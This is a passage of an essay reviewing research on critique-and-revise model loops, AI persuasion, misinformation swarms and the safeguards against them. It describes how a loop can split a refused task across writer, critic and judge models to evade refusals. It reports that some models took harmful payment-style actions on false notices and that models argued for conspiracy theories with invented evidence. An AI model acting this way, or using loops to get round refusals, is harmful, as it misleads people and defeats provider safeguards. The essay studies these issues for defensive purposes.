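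Another objection is that a loop finds whatever its judge labels a failure. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, changing only the judge moved the failure rate from 27.7% to 77.0%. Zhang and colleagues reply that the choice of writer mattered far more overall. It explained 73.9% of the variation across the 49 pairings of writer and judge, while the choice of judge explained 5.6%. They ran each pairing only once, so they can't separate how much of the remaining 20.5% came from particular combinations and how much from chance.

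Six other models also reviewed 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9% of them. This is limited reassurance, because models can share blind spots, and the studies with human labels found much larger errors. A better safeguard is to use a judge from outside the loop for the final verdict and have people label a sample of its decisions.

A successful loop also produces a file of working attacks, which would be useful to anyone who stole it. Defenders still need to keep the attacks for repairs and later tests. The bank's team could find its 274 false successes only because it had kept the replies and the judge's explanations.

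Researchers handle this material in different ways. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) releases the code and data for a system in which models collaborate on text that misleads classifiers, and presents it as a tool for testing one's own models. Tian and colleagues share SALF's code only with verified researchers who ask for it. Feffer and colleagues keep their raw attacks private but offer them to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. Zhang and colleagues reduce a different danger by giving the agents they test only simulated tools, so an agent that tries to delete a file deletes nothing.

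How widely this text is shared should depend on the harm it could do. The clinic could publish its chatbot's invented doors without harming anyone, but a reply with working instructions for serious harm should go only to the few people who need it to make the repair. Reading such text can also strain those people. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check their results, and they want red teams to plan for the strain on reviewers.

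## Misuse and what a loop adds to it

Suppose somebody wants to keep residents away from the clinic and writes a letter claiming that it sells their results to insurers. A critique-and-revise loop would improve that letter by the same steps it would use on the clinic's own letter. But a language model can write the letter in a single call, so the loop adds only the danger that comes from the extra rounds. Those rounds might make the letter more convincing, help the person behind it respond faster when the clinic denies the rumour, or reduce the work that person has to do.

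### Two views of what holds misuse back

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that the cost and slowness of human labour limited earlier influence operations. Their example is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They expect "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts to remove this limit. They define a swarm as a group of such accounts that keeps stable identities and memories, pursues a shared goal while varying what each account writes, adapts to responses as they arrive, and needs little human oversight.

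A swarm could adapt its messages in a process that resembles a loop. It could post many versions of a message, read the engagement figures and people's replies, and spread the versions that did best. The public would be the judge, and also the critic when people replied in words. Schroeder and colleagues imagine thousands of such experiments an hour. They say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the argument to Mali and Ethiopia, and adds that uneven training data in African languages may affect both what attackers can do and how well defenders can respond.

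Three writers took the other side in autumn 2026. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that people in experiments have agreed to give a message their attention, while people elsewhere can ignore it or close the window. Linch (2026), writing for the research group Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers persuasion broadly, including deception, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe. Linch puts current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at this, giving more weight to its apparently small effects in the world than to the experiments.

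Neither side denies that a model can persuade someone who is listening. They disagree about whether an attacker lacks readers or the ability to test and adapt messages quickly. A loop directly supplies that ability, but if the attacker lacks readers, it mostly improves a text that was already good enough.

### How much room one model leaves

A loop can add only what a single good model doesn't already provide. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

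| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters from the same group after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment, while the other leads come from a pooled estimate. The debaters chose the issues themselves, researched them for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000.

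The coaching was a kind of critique-and-revise loop, with people as the writers. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point in it. They went on to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance. Feedback can therefore change what a writer does without much changing the result. This is not strong evidence about models, because they can follow advice that a person typing under time pressure can't.

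The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

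A single model can supply that volume without a critic. It also gets criticism from the person it is talking to, who says which argument failed and why, and it can respond in its next message. A separate critic would help only if it noticed something the person's objection didn't reveal, so a loop probably adds little in long conversations.

Short texts may be different. A model limited to about fifty words had no lead over the coached debaters, and social media posts and text messages are often shorter than that. Word choice matters more in such short texts, and a critic might improve it. The experiments didn't test this, and Kronfeld and colleagues' results are not encouraging, since their short replies improved little in persuasiveness as scored by their own simulated readers.

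#### Plain requests and elaborate ones

In *Beyond Belief* (October 2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues provide evidence on how much effort it takes to produce a convincing misleading text. Four older models wrote 10,794 short narratives about recent events in response to requests for misinformation, which were either plain, included an example, or told the model to plan first. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, accepted about three quarters of the texts from each type of request. It rated the planned texts about as credible as the plain ones, and those based on an example slightly lower. Asking more insistently for manipulation lowered the average credibility from 0.84 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

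This result is weaker support than it appears for the view that text is easy to produce, because few of the texts appear to have been misinformation. When two people checked 150 of the accepted texts, they found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The judge's scores also correlated only weakly (0.22) with human ratings of trustworthiness. The experiment shows that a model can write plausible news from a simple request, and that longer instructions don't raise a model judge's scores. No writer received criticism of its draft, so the comparison doesn't show whether a loop helps.

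The judge would also have been a poor guide for a fraudster, because a loop that followed its scores would have moved the text away from fraud. On the same topics and events, it accepted 90% of texts written as news reports but only 45% of those telling the reader to do something, which most fraud has to do.

An attacker targeting an AI assistant may not even need a convincing text. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models 196 false notices from fictional organisations, along with simulated tools for actions such as making payments. Each model rated a notice's credibility and then received a user's request to act on it. Even when they had rated a notice untrustworthy, the models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the credibility ratings by about one point out of seven, but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Polishing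 the notices would presumably have helped an attacker just as little. The user's request had a much larger effect. When the user asked the assistant to handle the notice appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their level under direct requests for the action.

The trial on human readers proposed in the previous section would settle how much room for improvement is left if it tested the strongest available model both alone and in a loop. It should include both short posts and long conversations, because the answer may well differ between them.

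### Whether laboratory persuasion appears in the world

Most of the effect faded even in the experiments. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A persuader would therefore have to come back repeatedly to maintain the effect. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do this by staying in a community for months or years, but it would work only if people there read what the swarms write.

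In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Linch objects that giving away a few pence may be a poor guide to larger donations, which seems right. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

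#### What the 2026 elections show

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

It is a reasonable place to look, but the test is weak. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a real effect of half a point. Moreover, the experiments found AI's advantage in conversations, and an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation.

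Tadepalli's other election example is more informative. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose that everybody who replied moved by 12.9 points, the full effect in the experiments. Averaged over all the voters targeted, the shift would be

0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points

A loop that made the conversation 10% more persuasive would add 0.02 points to this average, while doubling the reply rate would add 0.22. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The text costs almost nothing, so most of that money is spent on getting people's attention.

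Words can also win attention, so a loop could work on the opening message, where replies provide quick feedback from real people. But measuring small improvements takes many people. For the same 80% chance of detection as in the proposed trial on readers, distinguishing a 1.7% reply rate from a 2.0% one takes about 32,000 people per version, or 64,000 in all. An operation that reached a million new people a day could run about fifteen such tests in that time. Tests that abandon bad versions early or look for larger differences would need fewer people. Still, thousands of useful experiments an hour would require an enormous audience.

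An influence operation can test its text on simulated readers instead of a real audience, but the experiments in the previous section showed that simulated readers' scores only loosely match what people think. Real readers would give reliable results, but the operation struggles to reach them. This seems the strongest argument against the idea that a loop lets influence operations adapt quickly, though it would weaken if simulated readers became much better at predicting real ones.

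#### Use is not effect

Reports on influence operations mostly establish that somebody used AI. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, documented five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far content spreads among real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed any minds, and he may be right, but he offers no measurement of their effect.

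Schroeder and colleagues also cite cases of use, such as deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Neither they nor Tadepalli points to an operation in which one model criticised another's text and the revisions then persuaded more people. A threat report that documented several models working together would be valuable evidence of use, but it wouldn't show whether the collaboration made the text more persuasive. A shortage of documented successes doesn't prove that there were none, because successful covert operations are the least likely to appear in a report. OpenAI's first report also concerned models that are now old.

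The best sign of persuasion outside a laboratory comes from the unauthorised experiment on ChangeMyView. Linch reports that the AI accounts appear to have changed people's minds at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In a separate OpenAI test, paid raters had put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th. Linch considers the experiment more realistic because the accounts lied about who they were, as real attackers would. But people go to that forum to have their opinions challenged. The experiment suggests that persuasion can work outside a laboratory once somebody is paying attention, and Simon and Tadepalli say that attention is hard to get.

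Some targets are programs, which don't need to pay attention in this sense. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network of websites, known as Pravda, that has few human visitors and seems to be written for the programs that collect training data for language models. Wei and colleagues survey attacks that plant false documents where automated fact-checkers look for evidence. In these cases, low readership is a poor measure of success.

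Fraud is another exception, so the election results offer little reassurance about it. A fraudster can profit from deceiving one target in a thousand, while a campaign that persuades voters at that rate has probably wasted its money. The fraudster also knows that a message worked as soon as a payment arrives, whereas a political operation can only guess whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

Social media companies could settle much of this, because when they find an operation they can often see which versions of a message went out, in what order, and who saw them. A useful report would cover what each model did, how many real people the text reached, and how their later behaviour compared with that of similar people who happened not to see it. To show that the loop helped, the companies would also need evidence that later versions did better than earlier ones for reasons other than a growing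 audience.

### Which safeguards work

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models argue better for the truth than against it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The researchers checked the theories and found that about nine in ten were false. The table shows how far belief moved, on a 100-point scale, in the direction the model was arguing.

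| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, then, the truth had no clear advantage. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no real difference either, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

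Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against it. In 14.8% of conversations, the model tried to promote the theory with accurate facts but failed to make the case for it, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did make the case, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's. True statements can mislead if the model leaves out context, and a fact-checker who examines them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

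Anyone running an influence operation would leave this instruction out. To stop them, a safeguard has to be part of the model, and GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it complied in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false.

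Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, participants learned that the model had misled them and then talked with a second model that rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But conditions were ideal because the correction came immediately and everyone read it. Outside the experiment, corrections must compete with other messages for attention.

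The last experiment also measured whether participants would post publicly in favour of a conspiracy theory. The share who would do so fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against the theory, and rose by at most 8.8 points, a change that was not statistically significant, after a model argued for it. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people can come to half-believe a conspiracy theory without wanting to spread it.

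#### Recognising a loop from its parts

Costello and colleagues told each model its full purpose in the instructions. In a loop, a single call may not include any sign of the purpose. A critic might receive only a letter and the question "Which sentence is hardest to believe?", and the clinic would ask the same question.

The critic does have to read the letter, though. It can refuse if the letter is a fake notice from a bank, but it may have no reason to object to an accurate but misleading account of a vaccine study. Whether a text is harmful can also depend on facts that aren't in it, such as whether one person is about to post it under two hundred names.

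A provider can look for patterns across calls, such as the same text coming back repeatedly with small changes. Ordinary editing produces similar patterns and is far more common. Suppose, for illustration, that one loop in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious loops and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Among 10,000 loops, it will flag about 100 innocent ones and, nine times out of ten, the malicious one. Fewer than 1% of the flagged loops will be malicious. This problem remains unless malicious loops are common or the detector is extraordinarily accurate. Such flags are better used to select accounts for closer review than to block them.

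If the calls go to several providers, each sees only part of the pattern. The providers could share information about suspicious accounts, though this would reduce their customers' privacy somewhat. None of this helps with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no provider sees the calls. The user can also train the model to stop refusing, much as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

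Loops may also matter more for these models than for the best commercial ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments, a small Llama model caught up with GPT-4o when a judge selected among its outputs. That method used selection rather than criticism, and few attackers could match the data behind the judge, but the result shows how extra computation can make up for a weaker model. GPT-5.2's refusals therefore protect people only to the extent that no other capable model will comply.

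#### Safeguards that ignore how the text was made

Schroeder and colleagues place most of their hope in social media platforms. They want platforms to look for accounts that behave in suspiciously coordinated ways, whatever the accounts write. They also want stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person, and less advertising revenue for fake engagement. These measures don't require anyone to decide what is true, and they work the same way whether a text took one model call or fifty. However, identity checks can endanger dissidents and exclude people without documents. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by imitating genuine grassroots movements, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive, not impossible. Detector operators should also be careful about who can get verdicts, because a loop can use any verdict as feedback, as the attacks on fact-checking systems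 showed.

AI assistants need safeguards of their own. In Kanaan and colleagues' tests, a simple warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%, which makes the assistant much less useful.

A provider could test whether a loop gets around its model's refusals by taking tasks the model refuses when it sees the whole purpose, dividing them among a writer, a critic and a judge, and counting how often the work gets done. Repeating the test with an open-weight model in one role would show how much the protection depends on every model refusing. The provider should also run its detector on ordinary customers' loops, because a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

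### What researchers publish and what the rules cover

Kronfeld and colleagues released the code and data for their loop, along with the prompts they used in the experiments. They withheld the refined prompts, the full list of rhetorical techniques with its definitions, and the profiles used to simulate readers. They think the loop adds danger mostly by making misuse more convenient, so they kept back the parts that would make the system ready to use.

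The reasoning for withholding the prompts is sensible, but the protection is limited. Somebody with the code can build a new set of simulated readers and run the loop again to produce refined instructions. One round takes about 21 model calls (one reply, eighteen readers, a summary of their comments and a revision of the instructions), so the maximum of 25 rounds takes about 525, plus some for condensing the readers' memories. An attacker would need some effort and a modest amount of money to do this. But nobody has shown that the refined prompts change minds, so the attacker might not gain much.

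Kanaan and colleagues made a similar choice. They plan to release their evaluation method and code, but will share the false notices only with researchers who ask. This seems a better way to decide what to withhold, because a finished notice is usable at once, while the method helps others test their own assistants.

Rules for AI companies treat manipulation unevenly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework that September. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to measures such as usage rules.

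Schroeder and colleagues propose that leading laboratories submit their models to standard persuasion tests. These tests should have models critique text as well as write it, because a model that refuses to write a false letter might still explain to another model why nobody would believe the letter.
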